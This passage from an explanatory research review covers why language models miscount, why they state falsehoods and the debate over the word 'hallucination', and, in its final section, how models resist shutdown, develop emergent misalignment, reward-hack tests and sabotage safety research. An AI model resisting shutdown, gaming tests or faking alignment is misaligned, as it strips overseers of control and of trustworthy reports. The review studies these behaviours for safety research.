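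Ablation gives a more direct test. If the late MLP were the only thing preventing the model from outputting a correct count, removing the MLP's output should restore the right number. Venkatesh set this output to zero in both Llama models and, in the larger one, also tried replacing it with its average over lists of different words. The table shows the answers, with correct ones in bold.

| Words in the list | Llama-3.2-1B, unchanged | 1B, MLP output set to zero | Llama-3.2-3B, MLP output set to zero | 3B, MLP output averaged |
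|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | **8** | 7 | **8** | **8** |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | **9** |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | **11** |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the smaller model, ablation corrected none of the wrong answers and made the only right one wrong. The model still answered 8 for ten apples, the case the explanation was meant to cover. Venkatesh calls the MLP a necessary component of the failure, but the failure occurred without it for lists of 9 to 11 words. In the larger model, both changes raised the score of the correct answer relative to the wrong one, and averaging gave the right answer for 8, 9 and 11 words. The late MLP therefore contributes to the error in that model, but removing it does not reliably reveal a correct count.

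Changing the prompt worked better. Llama-3.2-3B answered 10 when Venkatesh separated the words with commas, new lines or vertical bars, and also when the question began with "How many". Commas did not help Llama-3.2-1B, but it counted correctly when the repeated item was the digit 1 or 0 instead of a word. The paper contradicts itself about Qwen2.5-1.5B, since commas corrected the answer in the main results but no separator did in an appendix. These results show that the failure depends on the format, and that a model can miscount one list of ten items even if it is able to count to ten.

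### Looking for the letter count inside models

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) came to a similar conclusion about letters. The researchers tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on questions whose answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

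Probes nevertheless recovered the count of a letter from the activations at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. This evidence is stronger than Venkatesh's, because Datta and colleagues tested the probes on words the probes had not been trained on. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was above 90% for single tokens in the early layers, but it fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. Some of the information therefore seems to be lost between the word and the end of the prompt, before the last layers process it.

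The last layers then widened the gap in probability between each model's wrong answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final attention heads added about 9 percentage points to the gap and the final MLP added about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect came from the final MLP. Datta and colleagues say that these components suppress the correct answer, but they did not test whether removing or retraining them would fix the count.

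They also call the failure "structural" because larger and instruction-tuned versions of the models still had it. That conclusion is too strong, since the largest models tested had 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o counted letters correctly 89% of the time on Uzan and Pinter's questions, though these had a different mix of answers. Conde and colleagues almost eliminated GPT-4o's errors in counting the letter r by fine-tuning the model.

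Ait Hou and colleagues found readable counts in larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters. When a model gave the wrong number of items in a list, a probe still recovered the right number 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled labels did so only about 7% of the time. But a probe trained on lists of up to ten items predicted about 9.9 for every list of 11 to 15 items. It was accurate only within the range it was trained on, whereas we would expect a probe reading an exact tally to work beyond that range.

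### Which remedies have worked?

Anyone who blames the tokenizer should want to give the model better access to spelling. Rabe and colleagues did this by changing the architecture. In their "spelling bee" models, the embedding of each token is the average of two parts:

embedding = ½ (ordinary token embedding + spelling embedding)

The spelling embedding combines vectors for up to the first 16 bytes of the token (an English letter is one byte) and encodes their order. Rabe and colleagues trained models with and without this addition on the same data. In models with about 800 million parameters, the addition raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting letters and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. Neither model could spell a word backwards. Access to spelling helped, but the model with the addition still miscounted nearly three times out of four.

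If the late layers are at fault, a developer could alter them directly. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late MLP by multiplying it by −0.5. This corrected 20% of the errors on lists of odd length in Qwen 2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen 2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2-27B, although Gemma also tends to give even numbers for odd lists. The same kind of error can evidently need different repairs in different models. The repair was poor even in Qwen, where it corrected 84 answers but spoiled 182.

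Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, suspected that counting errors arise in the final output step. To score a possible next token, the network compares its last activations with a row of weights for that token. In the models Garcia studied, the direction that encoded the count was almost at right angles to the rows for the digits, so the count had little direct effect on their scores. This is weak evidence of a special fault, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles too.

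The remedies are more informative. Garcia retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9 in Qwen3-8B. When the model had to choose among those digits, its accuracy at counting the things named in a passage rose from 13.7% to 60.7%. Accuracy was almost the same, 60.3%, when it could choose any token in the vocabulary. But when the model wrote its reply freely, token after token, it never gave the right answer, so repairing the output step was not enough. Garcia then used LoRA to train a small adjustment to the query and value weights in attention, and accuracy in free writing rose from 7.2% to between 94.5% and 97.0%. But this training was on counting, so it may have taught the model a new way to count instead of reconnecting a count it already had.

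The simplest remedy was to change the instructions, which a user can do without a theory of late layers. When Ait Hou and colleagues asked for a list of the items before the total, Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B were right about 98% to 100% of the time, and OLMo 2-32B did almost as well. The results also show that these models can count such lists if they write out the steps, so the failure arises when they have to answer at once.

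That failure may come partly from training. Ait Hou and colleagues found that the two Qwen models already did better on even lists than on odd ones after pretraining, and that instruction tuning widened the gap. They also searched OLMo's training data for something that would explain its most frequent wrong answers, such as unusually common numbers, but found nothing.

### Newer and larger models

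Most of these experiments used models that are small or no longer current, so their accuracies don't show how well today's best models count. Rabe and colleagues report that many models now answer the standard question about "strawberry" correctly, but that small variants of it still cause errors in recent models. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models, with different reasoning settings, on counting letters in "raspberry" and in invented words. The models often counted the letters correctly in their written reasoning but still gave a wrong final answer.

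Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models, including several of the leading models of 2026, on a harder task. Each model had to count a long row of identical items, such as a's separated by commas, without using tools. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gave the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. The choice of symbols affected the results here too. One leading model could count to 89 with commas between the items but only to 19 with section signs (§).

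Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning did not raise the median capacity, although the typical model wrote 224 times as much with it on. Asking for a list did help, but on a task where the items differed. A model can write "1. apple, 2. banana" and see which item comes next. If all the items are the same, as in Dai and Fan's test, nothing in the text shows which one it has just counted. A user who needs such a count can have the model run a short program.

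Dai and Fan also tested whether six open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, used the count that a probe could read from their activations. At the end of the prompt, they changed the activations along the direction that encoded the count, so that the probe would read a different number. The models' answers almost never changed. The probe had found real information about the count, but the models were not using it at that point in the prompt to produce their answers.

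Changing the count at the items' own positions, about halfway through the network, did shift the answer in three of the six models. In another test, Dai and Fan replaced the activations for the last eight to twelve items with activations from a sequence of a different length. If these carried the running count, the model should have continued from the other sequence's total. The answer matched that total exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b.

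Whether a model uses a count can also change during training. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned to predict line breaks. Early on, ablating the part of its activations that would later represent the character count made no difference. As that representation formed and the model learned the task, the same ablation did more and more damage.

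## Why do models state falsehoods, and does the name for it matter?

Unlike a letter count, the existence of an article by Harmon and Weiss on sleep spindles can't be checked against the prompt, and a model without a search tool can rely only on its weights. When a model makes up such an article, people say that it "hallucinated", "confabulated" or "bullshitted". Each name suggests a different explanation of what went wrong inside the model, and so a different cure.

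### What the three names imply

A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there. Applied to a chatbot, the word suggests a sincere system with faulty input, which might improve if it had access to real sources. A person who confabulates fills a gap in memory with an invention and believes it. Calling a model's error confabulation suggests supplying the missing facts or getting the model to notice the gap. Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it.

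The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that "bullshit" is the right word for what ChatGPT produces. They separate hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, because its designers built it to write convincing text whether or not the text is accurate. They argue more tentatively that it also produces the hard kind, because if we take Dennett's intentional stance towards ChatGPT, it seems to aim to pass for an ordinary conversation partner, which would be misleading. On this view, a chatbot bullshits even when it is right, and giving it better sources would only make its text more convincing.

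Many researchers who use the word "hallucination" intend none of these implications. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) define it in purely behavioural terms, as false information that a language model outputs.

### Three ways a metaphor can fail

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three names. They treat a metaphor as a mapping from a familiar domain to one that we want to understand, as when people compare the mind to a machine and say they are "a little rusty". Such a mapping can fail in three ways:

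- The two domains may be too different. "Snakes are just big worms" leaves out that a snake can kill you.
- Nobody may know a workable way to match them up. Their example is "mathematics is poetry".
- The familiar domain may itself be unclear. "Life is hell" explains little, because people disagree about what hell is and know more about life.

They argue that "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Researchers define hallucinations differently but generally agree that they are conscious perceptual experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have such experiences. The word also describes the wrong kind of process, because hallucinations occur in perception, whereas writing is a kind of action.

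"Confabulation" also has several meanings in psychiatry. One could narrow it to false memories of one's own past, but a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. People also confabulate to make sense of their lives, but Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots do this. The abstract of the version they published in *Synthese* in 2026 discusses only hallucinating and bullshitting.

They object that calling ChatGPT's output "soft bullshit" still credits it with an agenda. They also think the argument for "hard bullshit" changes the subject twice, first from whether ChatGPT has intentions to whether we ascribe them to it, and then from ChatGPT's intentions to its developers'. The second objection is good, but the first is weak, because a speaker with no agenda also has no intention to mislead people about one. A more serious problem with "soft bullshit" is that the term applies to everything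 a chatbot writes, so it can't explain why a model gets Einstein's birthday right and an obscure person's wrong.

Pantsar and Fabry prefer to call an output "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". They expect the objection that "hallucination" is only a metaphor, and reply that some people will take it literally, much as programmers once took their own wishful mnemonics literally. This is plausible, and they cite research on people's tendency to humanise machines, but they don't test whether the word misleads anyone about chatbots.

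### The case for "confabulation"

A few months earlier, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) had defended the name in their title, *Confabulation*. They point out that it doesn't imply that a model perceives anything and that it carries less stigma than "hallucination". Healthy people also confabulate, they note, without meaning to deceive. They define confabulation as an impulse to make a consistent story out of the available information, even when there are too few details, and argue that it can be valuable, for example in creative writing.

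To test the idea, they trained a classifier to score texts from 0 to 1 on how much they resemble stories, and applied it to three collections of dialogue. False replies scored higher than true ones in all three: 0.620 against 0.518 in FaithDial, 0.658 against 0.561 in BEGIN, and 0.655 against 0.638 in HaluEval. But people, not models, wrote the labelled replies in FaithDial, and in HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false replies, the gap was only 0.017. Replies that were more like stories also tended to be more coherent, but the statistical model relating the two explained almost none of the variation (pseudo-R² = 0.004).

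These results show at most that false replies read slightly more like stories. They don't show that a model has a storytelling impulse or answer the objection that a chatbot has no past to misremember. Still, one advantage of "confabulation" over "soft bullshit" is that it implies a prediction. If models fill gaps, their falsehoods should cluster where they lack information.

### Why true training text still leads to falsehoods

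Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) reach a similar prediction without attributing any inner state to the model. They compare the task of producing a statement with the task of judging one to explain why a model pretrained on only true text would still write falsehoods.

Imagine a test that mixes true statements from the training distribution with an equal share of random false ones. Any language model can take it. We count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

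error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their actual share of the training distribution. If both corrections are small, a model that gets 10% of the test wrong will write falsehoods at least 20% of the time.

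The proof covers both ways a model can fail the test. If the model accepts a falsehood, it has given that falsehood a fair amount of probability, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects a truth, it has given that truth too little probability, but a calibrated model still gives the rejected statements as a group the right total probability. Most of that total goes to falsehoods, because they far outnumber the truths in the group.

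Some of these judgements are easy to learn because spelling and grammar follow patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, and every person has 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often a model will have to guess. He showed that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be missing from the data, and a pretrained model should get at least about that share wrong. The facts that appear once need not be the ones it gets wrong, because they are used only to estimate how many others it has never seen.

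With s as the share of facts seen once and N as the number of training examples, the bound for birthdays is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with at least 99% probability. For a perfectly calibrated model with s = 0.20, it guarantees an error rate of about 18% if N is 100 million, but only 8% if N is one million.

This argument does not involve attention or tokens. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the theory, Kalai and Vempala say that the cause is unrelated to the transformer architecture or the quality of the data. That version also had an odd notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026) notes that it counts whatever the documents contain as fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" if it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper avoids this by letting any set of statements count as errors.

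The theorem does not imply that falsehoods are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of answers and a calculator that outputs "I don't know" for everything else would never produce a falsehood, though it would be badly calibrated as a model of text.

The argument from facts seen once also fits Harmon and Weiss poorly. In the journal version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that publications usually appear many times, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers' references, so few of them should be one-off facts. Yet invented references have been a prominent problem. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, the problem is how the model represents its training text, and more repetition in that text may not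 fix it.

### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of how developers test their models. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer, or each part of it, as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

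Under such marking, a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 60% sure would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should say that it doesn't know. The table shows the average score for answering at several penalties.

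| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

This shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but it doesn't show that benchmarks made real models guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations could still cause them indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose data, training methods and finished models. The best evidence would come from comparing two models trained alike except for the marking scheme, but Kalai and colleagues don't offer such a comparison.

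Accuracy scores can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

### How a model decides whether to answer

The statistics predict how often a model will lack a fact, but not why it answers or declines a particular question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for what determines this inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. On the names of films, cities, songs and athletes, some directions were active mainly when the model could recall facts about the named entity, and others mainly when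 it could not.

They then steered the chat version of the model. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline more questions, while adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about people who don't exist. They had found these directions in the version from before chat training, so post-training seems to have reused an existing signal, which may be easier than creating one.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, components that favour declining to answer are active by default, but a familiar name activates other components that suppress them. Claude correctly said that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, whom the researchers had made up. When the researchers artificially activated the components for familiar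 names, Claude said that Batkin played chess.

A name can be familiar to a model even if the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that other people had written. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude didn't decline because it recognised his name, although it had no suitable paper to offer. Something similar could happen when a student asks for an article on sleep and memory, because the topic is familiar even if the model can't recall an article on it.

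These experiments count against one reading of "bullshit", that nothing inside a chatbot distinguishes what it has learned from what it hasn't. They don't show that the model cares about truth, because a popular myth can be as familiar to it as a fact. They fit the idea of gap-filling better, if we add that something in the model often detects the gap and that falsehoods appear when this detection fails.

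Both studies cover specific models that are no longer current, and other falsehoods may arise differently. For example, the neurons described in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* suggest that a model can make a mistake when assembling a reference as well as when deciding whether to give one.

### How well do the remedies work?

If falsehoods persist because tests reward guessing, developers should change how they score the tests. If a model declines to answer too rarely because its signal for familiar names activates when it shouldn't, they could train the model to decline, or monitor the signal from outside. If the fact isn't in the weights, the model needs to look it up.

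Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test the effect of marking on four leading models of late 2025. They had each model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If the answers disagreed, the system declined to answer. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers. The percentages of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
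|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also removed some right answers, so every model would have dropped on a leaderboard that counts only accuracy. When each error lost a point, the check raised every model's score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.28, so a developer choosing by that score would keep the check.

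Telling the models about the penalty also helped. Without the check, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better answering "I don't know" every time. They evidently overestimated their chances of being right. Better marking can't fix that until someone uses it to train or select models, and Kalai and colleagues did not train any models under the new scheme.

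These error rates are high, but SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard and newer models have replaced these four. We therefore can't infer from these figures how often a current assistant states a falsehood in ordinary conversation.

Abstention training has worked in experiments on smaller models. In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues trained a model to express certainty on the training questions it already answered correctly and uncertainty on the rest. The model became better at declining questions it couldn't answer, including in tasks it had not trained on. The choice of questions matters because fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar information can have the opposite effect. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which this reduced falsehoods at first but later increased them.

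An internal monitor warns the user without changing the model. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model wrote them. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's AUC was 0.90, meaning it ranked a random invented item above a random real one 90% of the time. A method that compares several sampled answers scored 0.71. Dai and Fan found that a model may not use the information a probe can read, but this is less of a problem for a monitor, which only has to predict errors.

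Repairing a model, by contrast, requires a signal that affects its output. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a direction in a model's activations that controls how unsure it sounds. They showed that how unsure the model sounded matched its actual uncertainty only moderately well. Steering the model along this direction reduced confident falsehoods in short answers by about 30%.

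Retrieval helps with facts that the weights lack, but the model may still misuse its sources. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases before answering. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support them, between 17% and 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without the database. This is better than Hicks and colleagues' account would suggest, but the errors are still common. Some answers also can't be looked up, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it, so a model with a search tool still needs to be able to decline to answer.

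### Does "hallucination" excuse developers?

Slater, Humphries and Hicks warn in the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that attributing agency to chatbots may shift blame away from their programmers and users. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that companies like the word "hallucination" because it hides a weakness in their product. They note that OpenAI admitted in a footnote to its GPT-4 report that the term might mislead people, but kept using it.

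The word "hallucination" does not have to excuse developers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, uses it while tracing the errors to training and testing, which developers control. The paper's explanation could provide a different excuse, because it spreads the blame over a whole field's leaderboards. But no leaderboard forces a company to release the model that guesses most. Kalai and colleagues also reject the claim that falsehoods are inevitable, which would excuse developers more effectively than any metaphor.

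A researcher could test whether the word itself shifts blame by describing the same error to two groups, as a "hallucination" to one and a "false statement" to the other, and asking who should pay for the damage. None of these critics reports such an experiment.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* locates the problem in who is responsible for a statement. A person who asserts something makes a commitment that the listener is entitled to hold them to. When a chatbot produces the same sentence, it may be unclear who has made that commitment, whatever we call the error.

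In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told them they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which was in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The company won partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and Walters had suffered no damage. OpenAI could have made the same defence if its warnings had called the errors "mistakes".

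## When a model cheats or disobeys, does it help to speak of motives?

People rarely ask what a chatbot wanted when it gets a birthday wrong, but they are more likely to ask when a model tampers with the tests it has to pass or keeps working after someone tells it to shut down. As with any use of Dennett's intentional stance, a motive that fits one such episode is useful only if it also predicts what the model will do when the situation changes. Researchers have checked such predictions for models that resisted shutdown and for models that learned to cheat, and got different results in the two cases.

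### Did models resist shutdown in order to survive?

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish, which looked like self-preservation. OpenAI's o3 did so often, sometimes even after Palisade had told it to let the shutdown happen.

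A model that wants to survive should resist deletion more strongly than shutdown. It should also resist when it has no work left to do, and rewording the instructions should make little difference. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested these predictions in a similar setup in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They suspected a simpler explanation, that the user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing, without saying which mattered more.

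The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied, meaning it asked for the next problem straight away (or, in the last row, accepted the shutdown). Each figure comes from 1,000 episodes.

| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| User says in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| User adds that the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
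| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Nobody had yet told Gemini to allow a shutdown, and the researchers counted any other action as non-compliance, including attempts to submit its answers early or save its work. The 7% therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of the shutdowns. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

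The rise from 84% to 100% is more informative, though the new wording changed two things. It gave the shutdown priority and told Gemini to keep asking for problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 episodes.

All three predictions failed, which counts against a strong survival drive, but the tests could have missed a weak one. The researchers raised the stakes only after they had made the instructions clear, when compliance was already at 100%. If they had threatened Gemini with deletion under the less clear instructions, a mild preference for survival might have lowered compliance from 84%. Gemini also often raised the possibility that it was being tested. It questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant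 episodes without an advance instruction, and in 89% with one. If a model doesn't take a threat seriously, its response is little evidence of how it would respond to a threat it did take seriously.

Palisade's follow-up also found that clearer wording reduced resistance, but not always to zero. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts, they worked less well than DeepMind's own. A member of Palisade's team later replied that Palisade had never claimed to find a survival drive, and that both groups attributed much of the behaviour to something like a drive to complete the task. They added that the priority instruction had not eliminated resistance in every model, and that with enough searching one can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. Palisade had found the resistance in about the second setup it tried, so it had not searched through thousands of prompts to produce it.

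This still leaves a kind of motive, which some readers found worrying. In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, one critic argued that the model recognises that a shutdown would frustrate its goal but gives explicit instructions more weight. On this view, clearer wording would fix this case but leave the same reasoning in place for others. A defender of the study replied that a goal from the user's prompt is safer than one the model carries between situations, because whoever sets the goal can also set limits on it. Another commenter suggested replacing the maths problems with a goal instilled by fine-tuning. If a model resisted shutdown to protect that goal, conflicting user instructions could not explain the resistance.

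The resistance may also be less common than the publicity suggested. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models it tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

The experiments replaced one motive with another that leads to different predictions, so they did not show that talk of motives is useless. A model that is trying to finish a task should resist other interruptions too, but should not resist a shutdown once it has finished. The remedy also differs, because a user can state which instruction takes priority.

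### Narrow training, broad misconduct

In the second case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The resulting model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others.

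If we describe the training only as behaviour, in which programming requests lead to insecure code, we should expect more insecure code. Describing it in terms of character gives us a reason to expect broader misalignment too, because someone who secretly puts security flaws into other people's programs may well be malicious in other ways. As a control, Betley and colleagues trained other models on the same insecure code but had the users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Writing flawed code for a lesson doesn't suggest malice, so we can predict this difference from the character description but not from the code alone.

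OpenAI researchers then looked for something like a character inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) first showed that the effect did not depend on code, since bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also produced it. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o was asked for ways to make money quickly and gave suggestions such as robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using only a score that went up for bad answers. A score carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so they suspected that the training drew on something the model already contained.

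To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million directions. They ranked the directions by how much their activity rose after the bad training, took the top 1,000, and steered the model with each to see which changed its behaviour. Ten stood out, and the most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona" direction, was active mainly on text by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by giving it a persona to play. Several of the others were active on sarcasm.

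Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and steering the misaligned models the opposite way suppressed theirs. Activity along this direction also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the study, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had chosen the direction partly for its higher activity in misaligned models. A model they had trained to cheat on real programming tasks provided a better test. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but the direction was more active in it than before that training, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight.

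Wang and colleagues proposed that a model learns many characters in pretraining, because its text contains many kinds of speaker, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. This explains the behaviour through training as much as through cognition. The reasoning models sometimes mentioned such characters in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy" persona.

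Retraining the insecure-code model on correct code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer, after only 35 training steps with about 120 examples. Retraining it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on correct code.

A single "bad character" also explains only part of the results, because it does not predict the different kinds of misconduct that different training sets produced. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, and a direction associated with sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control.

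### Attempts to repeat the result in 2026

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) have since found similar directions in four models that anyone can download. Steering along single directions produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in aligned models, and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these directions and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the suggestion that the characters come from pretraining.

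*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a direction for a bad persona before any misaligned model exists, and compares its effects with those of random controls of matching size. This answers a possible objection, that researchers who examine a misaligned model will always find some direction to call a bad persona. Because the direction exists before the narrow training, it could be a cause of the misalignment that follows and not just a description fitted to it afterwards.

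*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different explanation, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct and stable. To separate this from a shift towards a bad character, the paper proposes training a model on harmful data while also rewarding it for keeping its personas as distinct as before. If the assistant still moved towards harmful characters, the shift would not depend on this damage.

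### Why would permission to cheat make a model behave better?

Training on insecure code is an artificial way to make a model misbehave, but cheating can arise in ordinary training. Developers often reward a model for passing automated tests, and a model can pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that allowed such shortcuts. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims.

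The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat on the tests, but the misconduct did not spread.

Someone who thought only about behaviour would probably have tried to penalise the shortcut or repair the tests. The statement "this model exploits faulty tests" gives no reason to expect that approving of the exploit would improve the model's conduct elsewhere, but thinking about the model's character does. We don't think worse of poker players for bluffing, because the rules allow it, but we might distrust someone who bluffs about the state of a used car. If cheating spreads because it is evidence of bad character, permitting it should stop the spread by making it poor evidence.

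Bayes' rule makes the argument more precise. Suppose the model's training shifts it between a good character and a bad one according to which would better explain the examples:

new odds of bad to good = old odds × P(example | bad) / P(example | good)

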